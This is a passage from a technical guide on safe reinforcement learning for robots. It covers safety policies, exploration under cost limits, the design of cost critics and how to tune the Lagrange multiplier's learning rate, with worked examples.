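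The buffer's size also affects which states the agent trains on. Safe SLAC begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, so the networks first learn from behaviour that would be undesirable in the trained robot. A small buffer discards this data sooner, but it also discards the early accidents, which may be the critic's best evidence of where the hazards are. Once λ is updated from a separate set of recent costs, there is less reason to discard old data.

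### Resets anywhere, then one starting point

A simulator can put a robot into states that would be dangerous or impossible to arrange in reality, such as a drone halfway through a fall. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, used this ability in one phase of training but not in the next. They tested two tasks: CartPole, in which a cart moves to a chosen position while balancing a pole, and a task in which a drone flies to a chosen point in a small volume of air. Leaving the permitted space or tilting too far counts as a mistake and ends the episode. Both machines are unstable, so doing nothing leads to a mistake, and from some states no action can prevent one.

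In the first phase, the simulator reset the agent anywhere, and a safety policy learned to bring it back to calm states. For the cart, a calm state had a nearly upright pole and almost no movement. Critics learned how many steps the recovery would take and how close the agent would come to a forbidden state on the way. This phase lasted 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone.

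In the second phase, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues froze the safety policy, began every episode near a single state, and trained a new policy to reach goals. A switching rule decided at each step which policy would act:

1. Predict the safety policy's recovery time, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. If the agent is likely to come too close to a forbidden state, treat the recovery time as the maximum.
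2. If the predicted time exceeds an upper threshold, give control to the safety policy.
3. Once the goal policy's proposed action would leave a recovery time below a lower threshold, give control back.

On CartPole, the agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with about 98% for an ordinary agent that ignored safety. Some of this gap arose because the safety policy kept the cart from reaching goals near the ends of the track. The agent made between 0 and 27 mistakes per run of 500,000 steps. On the drone, it reached almost as many goals as the ordinary agent, though results varied more, and it made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps. The ordinary agent made far more mistakes on both tasks. The mistake counts exclude the first phase, which is meant to run in a simulator.

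The number of mistakes depended heavily on which pretrained safety policy was used. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four for the cart and used each in three runs. One led to no mistakes in any run, while the worst led to more than 25. All the cart's mistakes happened with the safety policy in control, so the rule had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that the critics had been trained on few similar states.

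Resetting anywhere did not prevent these gaps, because the safety policy steers toward calm states wherever it starts and spends little of its training elsewhere. The goal policy learns different behavior and takes the cart into states that were rare in pretraining. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest switching earlier when the critics disagree, rewarding visits to such states during pretraining, or continuing to train the safety policy in the second phase.

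The best thresholds differed between the two tasks. On the cart, setting both at 30 steps prevented all mistakes but kept the agent from reaching most goals, while setting both at 70 let it reach more goals but led to many mistakes. An upper threshold of 70 and a lower one of 30 gave the best compromise. On the drone, equal thresholds were safest, and a gap between them made the behaviour much less stable. Anyone using the method on another machine would have to tune the thresholds again, preferably in a simulator, since finding out that a threshold is too high means letting the robot fail. They would also have to define the calm states, a measure of distance from forbidden states, and a safety margin.

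The second phase stored every step in one buffer, whichever policy had produced it. At first, nearly all the data came from the safety policy, and a goal policy that learns from another policy's data tends to overestimate actions it has never tried. To counter this, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained 50 critics for the cart and 10 for the drone, instead of SAC's usual two, and used the lowest prediction. The mixed buffer therefore added another setting, the number of critics, that differed between tasks.

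### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Yang and colleagues also used two policies, a guide and a student. The guide learned in a controlled environment, where accidents were acceptable. It received a reward for the distance it moved at each step, under a limit on cost, and had no goal to reach. The student then learned the real task in an environment where the cost had to stay within the limit throughout training.

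In one method of sharing control, the student started each episode, and the guide took over for the rest of it as soon as a step incurred a cost. In another, the guide's share of control fell steadily over training, regardless of how the student was doing. The first method kept the cost within the limit throughout training on all three tasks, but the second failed on the two harder ones. Starting the student from a pretrained policy was not enough to keep training safe either.

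The mix of data also mattered. On the simplest task, when the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student did not learn a good policy of its own. When the student collected all of it, the final policy was good but the early episodes exceeded the limit. With mixed data, Yang and colleagues weighted each update by the student's probability of choosing the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy that had chosen it, and clipped this weight to between 0.1 and 2. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023), the lead author's dissertation, also gives hand-set sampling probabilities of 0.25 for the guide and 0.75 for the student.

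This rule switches only after the first unit of cost. That is sensible when the limit allows 25 steps in hazards, but it would be useless for the drone, whose first mistake ends the episode. The guide must also be trained on the same kinds of danger it will face in practice, because its training provides little information about safety in an environment where costs arise differently.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) ties the switch directly to the cost limit. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy already trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. Ignoring discounting, if the arena robot has used 15 of the 25 steps its cost limit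 allows, it carries on when the forecast is 8 but switches to the cautious policy when the forecast is 12.

The forecast grows when the agent's learned models of its surroundings disagree, so unfamiliar states cause an earlier switch, much as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues had suggested. SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on five simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. On the car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward. The rule needs no threshold in recovery steps, but someone still has to supply a policy that is safe from the outset and decide how much weight to give the models' disagreement. The method also needs a reset after every episode, so a person may have to carry a real car back each time.

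### Covering many states within the limit

The guide's reward for moving is a crude way to make it visit new places. In the dissertation, Yang replaces it with a direct measure of coverage. Let ρₜ(s) be the probability of being in state s at step t. The average over an episode of T steps is

ρ(s) = (1/T) (ρ₁(s) + … + ρ_T(s)),

and its entropy is

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s).

Entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. If the arena had four regions and the robot divided its time equally among them, H would be log 4, or about 1.39. If it spent 85% of its time in one region and 5% in each of the others, H would be about 0.59. The agent receives no task reward and has to maximise H(ρ) while keeping the expected cost under d.

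State entropy differs from the action entropy that SAC rewards, because a robot can steer at random and still stay in one corner. Yang and colleagues saw this in a guide trained for action entropy alone, which was safe but explored little. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that maximising action entropy is bad practice when cooperating agents have strict safety requirements, and proposes rewarding novel observations instead.

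Because real states are continuous, Yang's algorithm, constrained entropy maximisation (CEM), cannot simply count visits. It estimates entropy from the distance between each visited state and its k-th nearest neighbour. Larger distances mean the visits are more spread out. Like Safe SLAC, CEM updates λ from the real, undiscounted costs of new episodes. On five tasks, it was the only one of four methods that both explored widely and met the limit. A method with no constraint explored widely but unsafely, while two versions of SAC with a multiplier were safe but left much of the safe area unvisited.

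A person still chooses the episode length, the size of each policy update and k. In a simple navigation task, values of k from 25 to 100 made little difference. Short episodes slowed exploration, while long ones made the limit harder to meet. Large updates sometimes caused exploration to collapse, and with small ones the agent took longer to become safe.

If episodes can begin in any state, the starting states alone provide coverage, and an agent could score well by standing still, which would defeat the objective. Yang therefore concentrates on problems with few starting states. Starting episodes in any state is useful for teaching recovery, as in the CartPole experiment, but it is a poor way to teach exploration.

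Yang then used three kinds of policy as guides for new tasks. An unconstrained explorer helped the student earn reward quickly but barely improved safety. A very cautious guide kept training safe, but the student ended up earning less reward than one that learned from scratch. The CEM guide gave quick learning and safe training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unconstrained explorer, because Yang switched off the rescue mechanism for it, expecting an unsafe rescuer to make matters worse.

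Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, class CEM among methods that work by heuristics and lack guarantees of reaching the best solution. They replace the moving multiplier with a fixed weight β on the squared excess:

maximise H(ρ) − β max(0, C − d)².

Here ρ covers actions as well as states, and the costs are discounted. The paper proves that, in finite problems, the final policy comes close to the best achievable entropy with only a small constraint violation. This guarantee is more useful than one about the average of all the policies produced during training, since people deploy only one policy. The theory helps with choosing β, and the method worked with a range of values in a grid world. But someone still has to choose β, and the proof doesn't cover robots with continuous sensors.

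A designer who knows which states matter can also directly limit how often the agent visits them, as Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) do in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the arena, the usual cost limit already caps the share of time the agent spends inside hazards, and a designer could set a separate, lower cap for the area around a doorway. The designer then doesn't have to tune a cost function, but someone still has to draw the regions and choose the caps.

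### Starting easy and getting harder

A curriculum deliberately changes the training states as the agent improves. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) divides curriculum learning into generating tasks, ordering them, and transferring knowledge from one to the next. In the arena, a simple curriculum might start the robot far from any hazard and move the starting positions closer over time.

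Such a curriculum can leave the multiplier λ too low for the hard starts. While the starts are easy, cost stays below the limit and λ shrinks towards zero. When the hard starts arrive, the robot has almost no penalty on cost, and it will spend many steps in hazards before λ recovers. Holding λ above some minimum, or introducing hard starts gradually, should reduce the time spent in hazards.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) has an artificial teacher choose which states the agent, or student, trains on by stepping in to keep it safe. The paper compares these interventions to training wheels on a bicycle, which prevent falls at first but eventually hold the child back. The teacher learns when to change interventions by trying a curriculum on one student, measuring the result, and trying an improved version on a new student. People still have to design the interventions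 and train several students.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) varies the cost allowance instead of the layout. It adds the remaining allowance to the agent's observations, so a robot that has used 20 of its 25 steps receives the number 5 as an input. This matters where two routes cross. Each route may be safe as a whole, but a robot that takes the higher-cost half of both will exceed the limit. At the crossing, the robot can't tell how much of its allowance it has used unless its observations include the remaining amount.

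The starting allowance is part of the start state. Sootla and colleagues begin with a strict allowance and loosen it towards the target, because they had noticed that strict allowances usually led to smaller bursts of cost. One version adjusts the allowance with a controller that responds to the current and accumulated gap between planned and measured cost. Another learns whether to tighten, hold or loosen the allowance. A person sets the planned schedule for both versions, as well as the controller's two gains and maximum step in the first, and the learning rate and tolerance in the second. The schedule must start loose enough for the agent to do the task, or it runs into the problem with tight limits that Latyshev and colleagues described.

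### Keeping violations in their own buffer

As the agent becomes safer, violations become rarer in its data. When it spends as many steps inside hazards as the arena's limit allows, a random batch of 256 steps contains about six of them. If the agent improves to one such step in a thousand, fewer than a quarter of batches contain any, and the cost critic may gradually become less accurate near hazards. Storing violations in a separate buffer lets the algorithm include a fixed number in every batch.

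The evidence for this choice is less direct than for the others. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes a method by Thananjeyan and colleagues that uses previously collected data to learn where violations occur before the main policy begins training. A separate recovery policy then steers the agent out of danger. This supports teaching the agent about violations early, but it doesn't establish what share of each later batch violations should make up.

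Drawing too large a share of examples from the violation buffer can exaggerate risk. Suppose a certain turn ends in a collision one time in ten. If half the examples of that turn come from the violation buffer and half from the ordinary one, the critic will learn that it ends in a collision half the time. Weighting the collisions by 0.2 and the rest by 1.8 corrects this. If a turn always has the same outcome, extra copies do not bias the prediction and only give that turn more weight in training. In either case, the cost estimate used to update λ should not include examples from the violation buffer, because λ would then rise however safely the robot was driving.

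### Signs of a bad distribution

Return and average cost can both look good even when the training states are badly chosen, so it helps to map results by starting state. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues mapped success for each combination of the cart's starting position and goal, and found that it fell towards the ends of the track. For the arena, the equivalent would be to map the cost for each range of starting distances to the nearest hazard.

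| Sign | Likely problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost near the limit, with a few episodes far above it | Easy starts offset hard ones | Report cost by type of start, and for the worst tenth of episodes |
| λ rises while new episodes are under the limit, or falls while they are over | Old data in the cost estimate | Plot the estimate beside the real cost of new episodes |
| Critics disagree sharply just before failures | Too little data from those states | Reset the simulator to those states and test recovery from them |
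| Mistakes vary more between pretrained policies than between seeds | Uneven coverage in pretraining | Pretrain several policies and run several seeds with each |
| Cost jumps on new layouts or at a new curriculum stage | Starts too narrow, or λ too low after easy training | Test on unseen layouts throughout training |
| Coverage looks wide but the agent hardly moves | The starts supply the coverage | Measure coverage from one starting state |
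| The critic predicts low cost just before recorded accidents | Violations too rare in its batches | Count violations per batch and compare predictions with what happened |

Checking the input to λ first makes sense because the comparison uses only numbers that the training code already produces, and because a wrong cost estimate can make a good network or learning rate look bad.

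## Designing the policy and critic networks

The arena robot needs a policy network, a reward critic and a cost critic. For each network, the designer chooses the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the function each unit applies to its input. Researchers mostly copy these choices from ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no cost limit.

### Size, activation and normalisation

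Extra width lets a network distinguish more kinds of state. A network with 60 sensor readings as input, two hidden layers and one number as output has about 8,000 weights if each hidden layer has 64 units, and about 81,000 if each has 256. The larger network can represent the edge of a hazard more sharply, but it can also fit noise in the data. Extra depth lets a network combine features that earlier layers have computed, such as "near a hazard" and "moving fast".

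Each unit applies an activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs. Tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, and ELU and SiLU are smoother variants of ReLU.

Published network sizes and activations vary widely. PPO code often has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, while code for legged robots often has layers of up to 512 ELU units. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two layers of 256 ReLU units. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three layers of 128 ReLU units for the policy. Its critics each have two layers of 256 units, with ReLU in the reward critics and SiLU in the cost critics. The policy learns from the cost critic's gradient, so a smooth cost critic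 probably helps.

Researchers seldom test these choices under safety constraints. One exception is *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns from recorded data which states are safe and uses the result to keep a simulated ground vehicle from colliding. The vehicle stayed safe in 98.3% of trials with two layers of 256 units and in 97.0% with two layers of 64. The failure rate therefore rose from 1.7% to 3.0% with the smaller network, though the paper treats the drop in safety as minor. The smaller network's result varied by about 1.2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

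The larger studies disagree about width and depth, and they don't settle what a cost critic needs because they have no cost limit. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varies only the width of its critics, from 256 to 4,096 units, because earlier work had found that extra width helped more than extra depth. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) found that extra depth helped more for agents that learn to reach goals without a designed reward. Its eight-layer networks with a width of 256 outperformed the widest four-layer networks in all three environments tested.

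Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, is better supported by evidence. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it the most important architectural element for critics of ordinary size, on tasks where a simulated dog and humanoid had to run, also without a cost limit.

Rescaling the critic's training targets can also help. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with PopArt, which keeps the targets in a standard range as their size changes. The algorithm converts the critic's predictions back to units of cost before comparing them with the remaining allowance, because otherwise it would enforce the wrong limit.

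The policy and critics can also share their early layers, which saves computation, especially when the input is a camera image. But the robot receives some reward at almost every step and a cost at only a few, so errors in predicted reward could dominate the training of the shared layers, which would then represent hazards poorly. Separate networks avoid this problem and need little extra computation when the input is a short list of sensor readings.

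### Why the cost critic is the delicate part

A robot that just meets the arena's limit has a cost of zero on 39 steps out of 40. Nonzero costs are even rarer in driving simulators. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that the cost there usually appears only at the moment of collision. The cost critic learns to predict the current cost plus its own discounted prediction for the next state, so information about a collision spreads back to earlier states gradually. Until it has spread far enough, the critic treats the approach to a wall as safe.

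If a reward critic overrates every action by the same amount, the robot still chooses the same action. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which trains agents from recorded data, argues that the reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, while a cost critic that underestimates costs can make the policy unsafe. The argument applies most strongly to algorithms that compare the predicted cost with a limit. In PPO with a multiplier, a constant error cancels out of the advantage, and λ depends on measured costs, but errors that differ between actions are still harmful.

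Predictions also tend to come out too low, because the policy seeks out actions with low predicted cost. Suppose that two turns each have a true future cost of 2, and that the critic predicts 1.5 or 2.5 for each with equal probability. The policy takes the turn with the lower prediction. That prediction is 2.5 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is

0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.75.

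Neither turn is safer than the other, yet the chosen one looks cheaper than it is.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in CPO and a PID-controlled Lagrangian method. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's cost predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low in both methods.

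If the critic underestimates cost, the agent drives into the hazard, and the accident provides data that can correct the critic. Overestimates can last much longer, because the agent stays away and never collects the evidence that the place is safe. It may then give up a good route for the rest of training.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, using only a signal of whether one had occurred. Their training loss raises the prediction for actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the replay buffer. A hand-set weight controls the size of the overestimate. Before each move, the agent samples up to 100 actions and prefers those with a low predicted risk. This selection tends to favour actions whose risk is underestimated, which the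 critic's deliberate overestimate helps offset. In five simulated domains, the method cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods. It could not prevent every failure, because the critic needs some failures to learn from.

Gao and colleagues' method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, which reduced violations while keeping return at a similar level. Adding the same extra cost to every state worked less well. Return fell with constants of 3, 5 and 15, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

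### Combining several cost critics

Another way to add caution is to train several cost critics from different random starting weights and use the highest prediction. The predictions tend to differ most where data is scarce, so this adds more caution there. *SGPC* describes standard SAC with a multiplier as using the lower prediction of two reward critics but having only one cost critic.

In the two-turn example, taking the higher of two independent predictions for each turn raises the average prediction for the chosen turn from 1.75 to 2.06, close to the true value of 2. Using more critics makes the estimate more cautious. The table shows the average estimate for a single action with a true discounted cost of 2, when each critic's error is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

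| Number of critics | Lowest prediction | Mean prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.77 |

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the highest of four critics' predictions to decide which actions to block. In an arena with a cost limit of 25, which corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5, this could put an acceptable action slightly over the limit. Doubling the standard deviation of the predictions would double the added caution, so the number of critics that works on one task may be too many on another. The paper's critics had the largest errors on a running task with a speed limit, and the agent was also more cautious there.

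Real critics train on the same data, so they share many errors that taking the maximum can't remove. The added caution is therefore smaller than in the table. When Gao and colleagues used the higher of two cost critics' predictions on two navigation tasks, the predictions were still too low, though by less than with one critic.

The maximum can enter the algorithm in two places, and the effects differ. In the policy update, it adds caution once. In the critics' training target, each prediction includes the next state's prediction, so the caution accumulates. If taking the maximum adds b at each step, the total excess approaches

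γb / (1 − γ).

With a discount γ of 0.99 and b of only 0.01, that is about 1, or two-fifths of the arena's discounted limit.

This accumulation may explain the results of Latyshev and colleagues, who compared ways of combining cost critics. In the training target, taking the maximum caused overestimates and worse solutions, taking the minimum caused dangerous violations, and taking the mean worked best. In the policy update, the maximum was safer than the mean. They chose the mean of five critics because it gave good enough cost estimates without hurting performance. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reduces the accumulation by drawing twice at random from its four critics for each target and taking the higher prediction. The algorithm can draw the same critic both times, so a quarter of the targets have no added caution.

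There is little evidence on the best number of critics. Cheng and colleagues averaged six cost critics, which made cost estimates steadier and lowered cost during training, but their algorithm was already stable with one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) tested 1, 3, 5 and 10 pairs of reward critics on a walking task with a speed limit. Three pairs did better than one, and five or ten added little. Taking the minimum across all pairs made reward estimates too low and hindered exploration.

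Studies without constraints also give mixed results. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), cutting the number of critics from ten to two lowered the average success rate from 73% to 69% for one algorithm and from 37% to 30% for another. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found little difference between using two critics and using four on two datasets of recorded running. Two or three cost critics seem a reasonable start, and more seem worth adding only if their predictions differ widely.

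A designer can also stabilise the cost critic without taking a maximum. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* trains its critics to predict several points of the distribution of future cost and leaves some of those points out of the training target. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a regularising term to the cost critic's loss. Without that term, cost on the hazard arena settled more slowly and varied more.

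### A separate λ for each state

A single multiplier λ penalizes predicted cost equally in every state. A λ of 2 might make a robot too cautious on open floor and still be too low in a narrow gap between hazards. A multiplier network takes the state s as input and outputs a separate λ(s), which can be near zero on open floor and large in the gap. With this network, the algorithm requires V(s) ≤ d in every state, where V(s) is the expected discounted cost from s and d is the cost limit, so low costs from some starting states can no longer offset high costs from others.

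Earlier work trained such networks by gradient ascent, the usual rule for a single λ. With w standing for the network's weights and η for the learning rate, the update is

w ← w + η × average of (V(s) − d) ∇λ(s),

where ∇λ(s) is the change in λ(s) per unit change in each weight. Zhang and colleagues explain why this makes training oscillate. Even a single λ lags behind the policy and overshoots. A network also spreads each mistake, because raising λ at the edge of a hazard raises it on the safe floor nearby. Once the robot avoids the hazard, those states become rare in the data, and later updates can erase a penalty that is still needed.

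The size of the correction is also wrong. Suppose λ(s) = w × x(s), where x(s) is one feature of the state. An excess cost e changes w by ηe × x(s), and so changes λ(s) by ηe × x(s)². For the same excess cost, a state with x(s) = 3 gets nine times the correction of a state with x(s) = 1.

Their Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network, or ALaM, first calculates what λ should become in each sampled state:

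target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ (V(s) − d)).

Here ρ is a penalty factor. If λ(s) is 2, ρ is 5, the predicted cost is 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, the target is 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3. The network learns to match these fixed targets by reducing the squared error. The policy's loss also gains a term that grows with the square of the excess cost, which penalises a violation immediately, before the multiplier network has adjusted.

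Zhang and colleagues added ALaM to SAC and compared it with seven other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over the tasks. SAC with a single λ and SAC with a gradient-trained multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control was steadier but often lost return. When they kept the rest of ALaM but went back to gradient ascent, training oscillated more, and both return and safety got worse.

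This last comparison is the best evidence for the regression step, because nothing else changed. The overall ranking is less certain, because two of the baselines were on-policy methods, which often need more than 4 million steps. The paper also rescales the scores by the best and worst results on each task, so they depend on which algorithms were included. It proves that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes exact function approximation and a convex problem, and neither assumption holds with neural networks.

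Maps of the learned λ look physically sensible. As the robot's speed rose, λ increased around obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake, and decreased inside them, which a faster robot leaves sooner. The gradient-trained network gave nearly the same high λ everywhere at high speed.

ALaM still leaves many settings to a person:

| Setting | Value in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Limit on discounted cost in each state | 0.1 |
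| Policy updates between multiplier updates | 200 |
| Gradient steps per multiplier update | 5 |
| Actions sampled to estimate V(s), each scored by the higher of two cost critics | 5 |
| Growth of ρ when violations are large | 1% per update |
| Maximum ρ | 5 |

The multiplier network also has its own learning rate, one tenth of the other networks' rate. The limit of 0.1 is very strict because, with a discount of 0.99, one step that is certain to be inside a hazard exceeds it unless that step is at least 230 steps in the future.

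In some states, no action can meet the limit, so the target for λ rises at every update. The cap on ρ slows the rise but doesn't stop it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, warn that such unbounded multipliers cause numerical problems. They instead used a fixed penalty weight of 5 on the excess cost, then corrected the policy's proposed action with the cost critic before the agent acted. A multiplier network is worth its extra settings mainly when the limit has to hold in each state. For an average limit like the arena's, a single λ is simpler.

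### A procedure for choosing the networks

1. Start with separate networks for the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic, each with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. For an off-policy algorithm, use two cost critics and add layer normalisation to all the critics. Keep a single λ unless the limit applies to each state.

2. At intervals during training, run new episodes with the current policy and compare the cost critic's predictions with the discounted cost that followed. With a discount of 0.99, use only states with at least 300 steps left, so that the end of the episode doesn't cut off much of the cost. *SGPC* uses a cheaper comparison, between the average prediction on a batch from the replay buffer and the average measured cost of recent episodes. It is only a rough check, because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

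3. Record the errors near hazards separately. A critic that predicts almost no cost anywhere can have a small average error when violations are rare. Also record how much the cost critics disagree and, with a multiplier network, the largest λ.

4. Use these records to decide what to change:

| What the records show | What to change |
|---|---|
| Predictions too low near hazards, with few violations in the training batches | The training data |
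| Predictions too low near hazards despite plenty of violations, with a large error on the training data too | The cost critic: make it wider, or add layer normalisation |
| Small error on the training data, large error on new episodes | The cost critic: make it smaller, regularise it, or collect more data |
| Predictions too high, and the robot avoids safe areas | The way of combining critics: use the mean in the training target, or fewer critics in the maximum |
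| Accurate predictions, but cost swings around the limit | The learning rate of λ, not the networks |

5. Change one thing at a time and repeat the comparison with several seeds. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of driving agents with the same configuration, and the share of episodes with more than four times the allowed cost differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points between the sets. A difference of that size between two network designs could easily be chance.

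## Setting the learning rates

If the robot's cost still swings around 25 when the cost critic is accurate, the learning rates are the likely cause. A learning rate sets how much each update changes the parameters being trained. A Lagrangian method has three, for the policy, the critics and the multiplier λ. Their ratios matter as much as their sizes, because each part learns from what the others produce. If the critics lag behind the policy, their estimates reflect an earlier policy's behavior. If the policy lags behind λ, then λ keeps rising in response to violations that the policy is already learning to avoid.

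### Fast policy, slow multiplier

The SafePO manual lists a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy and critics in PPO, and its example code uses a rate about a hundred times higher, 0.035, for λ. The two rates aren't comparable because λ changes once per batch of experience, while the policy takes many small steps on each batch. In the runs of Tetteh and Fleming, a batch held 20,000 steps of experience, which PPO split into groups of 64 and went through up to 40 times. The policy could take about 12,500 gradient steps for every step of λ.

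The theory requires λ to change more slowly than the policy. If the policy has time to settle under the current λ, the remaining excess cost shows which way λ should move. But *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that training may then produce many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that shows what λ's rate η does. After K updates, the best λ found so far is worse than the ideal one by at most

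D²/(2ηK) + ηG²/2 + average policy error,

where D is the distance from the starting λ to the ideal one, and G is the largest possible excess cost. The first term shrinks with more updates, and it shrinks sooner when η is large. The second doesn't shrink at all unless η does, so a constant rate can leave a permanent error. The third depends on how well the policy solves its own problem between updates of λ.

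Chen and colleagues control that third term by assuming that the penalised objective is strongly convex in the policy's weights, roughly a single valley with curved sides. They acknowledge that this is generally untrue in reinforcement learning. Their guarantee on cost also covers only the average over all policies produced in training.

Practice departs from the theory in other ways too. PPO only partly optimises the policy before λ changes again, so λ can drift from the right value even if it starts there. Many codebases also reduce the policy's learning rate to zero over the run. If λ's rate stays constant, the gap between the two rates narrows just when training should be settling.

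Making more passes over each batch acts like raising the policy's learning rate. On a racing task with a cost limit of 25, Tetteh and Fleming's runs of PPO with a multiplier λ finished at an average cost of 55.8 with 10 passes and 20.9 with 40. This fits the theory, since a policy that learns more between updates of λ adapts better to each new value. But there were only five runs, and the two groups also differed in their seeds and, slightly, in their starting λ.

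### One update, two answers

SafePO's example starts λ at 0.001, with a rate of 0.035, a limit of 25 and an episode cost of 50. The update rule given earlier, plain gradient ascent, yields

0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

SafePO updates λ with Adam rather than plain ascent. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. On the first step that ratio is 1 or −1, whatever the size of the violation, so λ moves by the learning rate, to 0.036.

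The code divides by 1 + λ, so reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) in the policy update and cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). After one update of λ, plain ascent would give weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and the robot would start avoiding hazards almost at once. Adam gives 0.97 and 0.03, so the robot behaves much as before.

Tetteh and Fleming's logs show the same effect. One driving run exceeded the limit by 45 in its first batch and another by 150, and λ went from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. With the rate at 0.035, λ never changed by more than 0.046 in one update. Most of their runs had 50 updates, so λ could not have passed about 2.3 however badly the agent drove. At a steady 0.035 per update, λ would take 29 updates to reach 1, more than half of a 50-update run.

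Adam adds further delays because each step depends on past gradients. At its usual settings, it averages the excess over roughly the last ten updates. If cost has been at 50 for a long time and then drops to 20, below the limit, λ keeps rising for about 17 more updates. Adam also divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, which it averages over about a thousand updates. If cost is 150 over the limit for ten updates and then 5 over for forty, λ ends up moving only about a tenth as fast as it would have without the first ten.

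A learning rate of 0.035 is cautious with Adam but can be very aggressive without it, so it is worth checking which optimiser a library uses before copying its rate. OmniSafe's manual gives the formula for plain ascent, but its source code lets the user choose the optimiser, and Tetteh and Fleming used Adam in their OmniSafe runs.

### Why λ overshoots

Plain ascent adds up every past excess. λ therefore keeps rising as long as cost is over the limit, even if cost is falling fast, and it is too high by the time cost gets there. A simple model shows when this leads to oscillation. Suppose that the robot's cost would settle at 60 − bλ if λ stayed fixed, and that each update closes a fraction a of the gap between the present cost and that level:

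C ← C + a (60 − bλ − C)

λ ← λ + η (C − 25)

Let x be the excess cost, and y the distance of λ from the value at which cost settles at 25. The two rules become

x ← (1 − a) x − ab y

y ← y + η x.

The solutions are combinations of powers rᵗ, where t counts updates and r solves

r² − (2 − a) r + (1 − a + abη) = 0.

Cost swings back and forth when this equation has no real roots, which happens when a² < 4abη, or

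η > a/(4b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 20, the threshold is 0.00125. The swings die out if η is below 1/b, which is 0.05 here, and grow if η is above it. In the table, the robot starts at a cost of 60 with λ at zero. The final value of λ is 1.75.

| Rate of λ | Updates until cost is within 5 of the limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 184 | Cost settles from above |
| 0.00125 | 68 | Cost settles from above |
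| 0.01 | 13 | Cost falls to 11, then swings with shrinking size |
| 0.035 | 7 | Cost falls to zero, and the swings take about 46 updates to halve |
| 0.06 | 5 | The swings grow |

At a learning rate of 0.01, cost reaches the limit on the 14th update, when λ is 3.1. That is nearly twice what the robot needs, so cost keeps falling.

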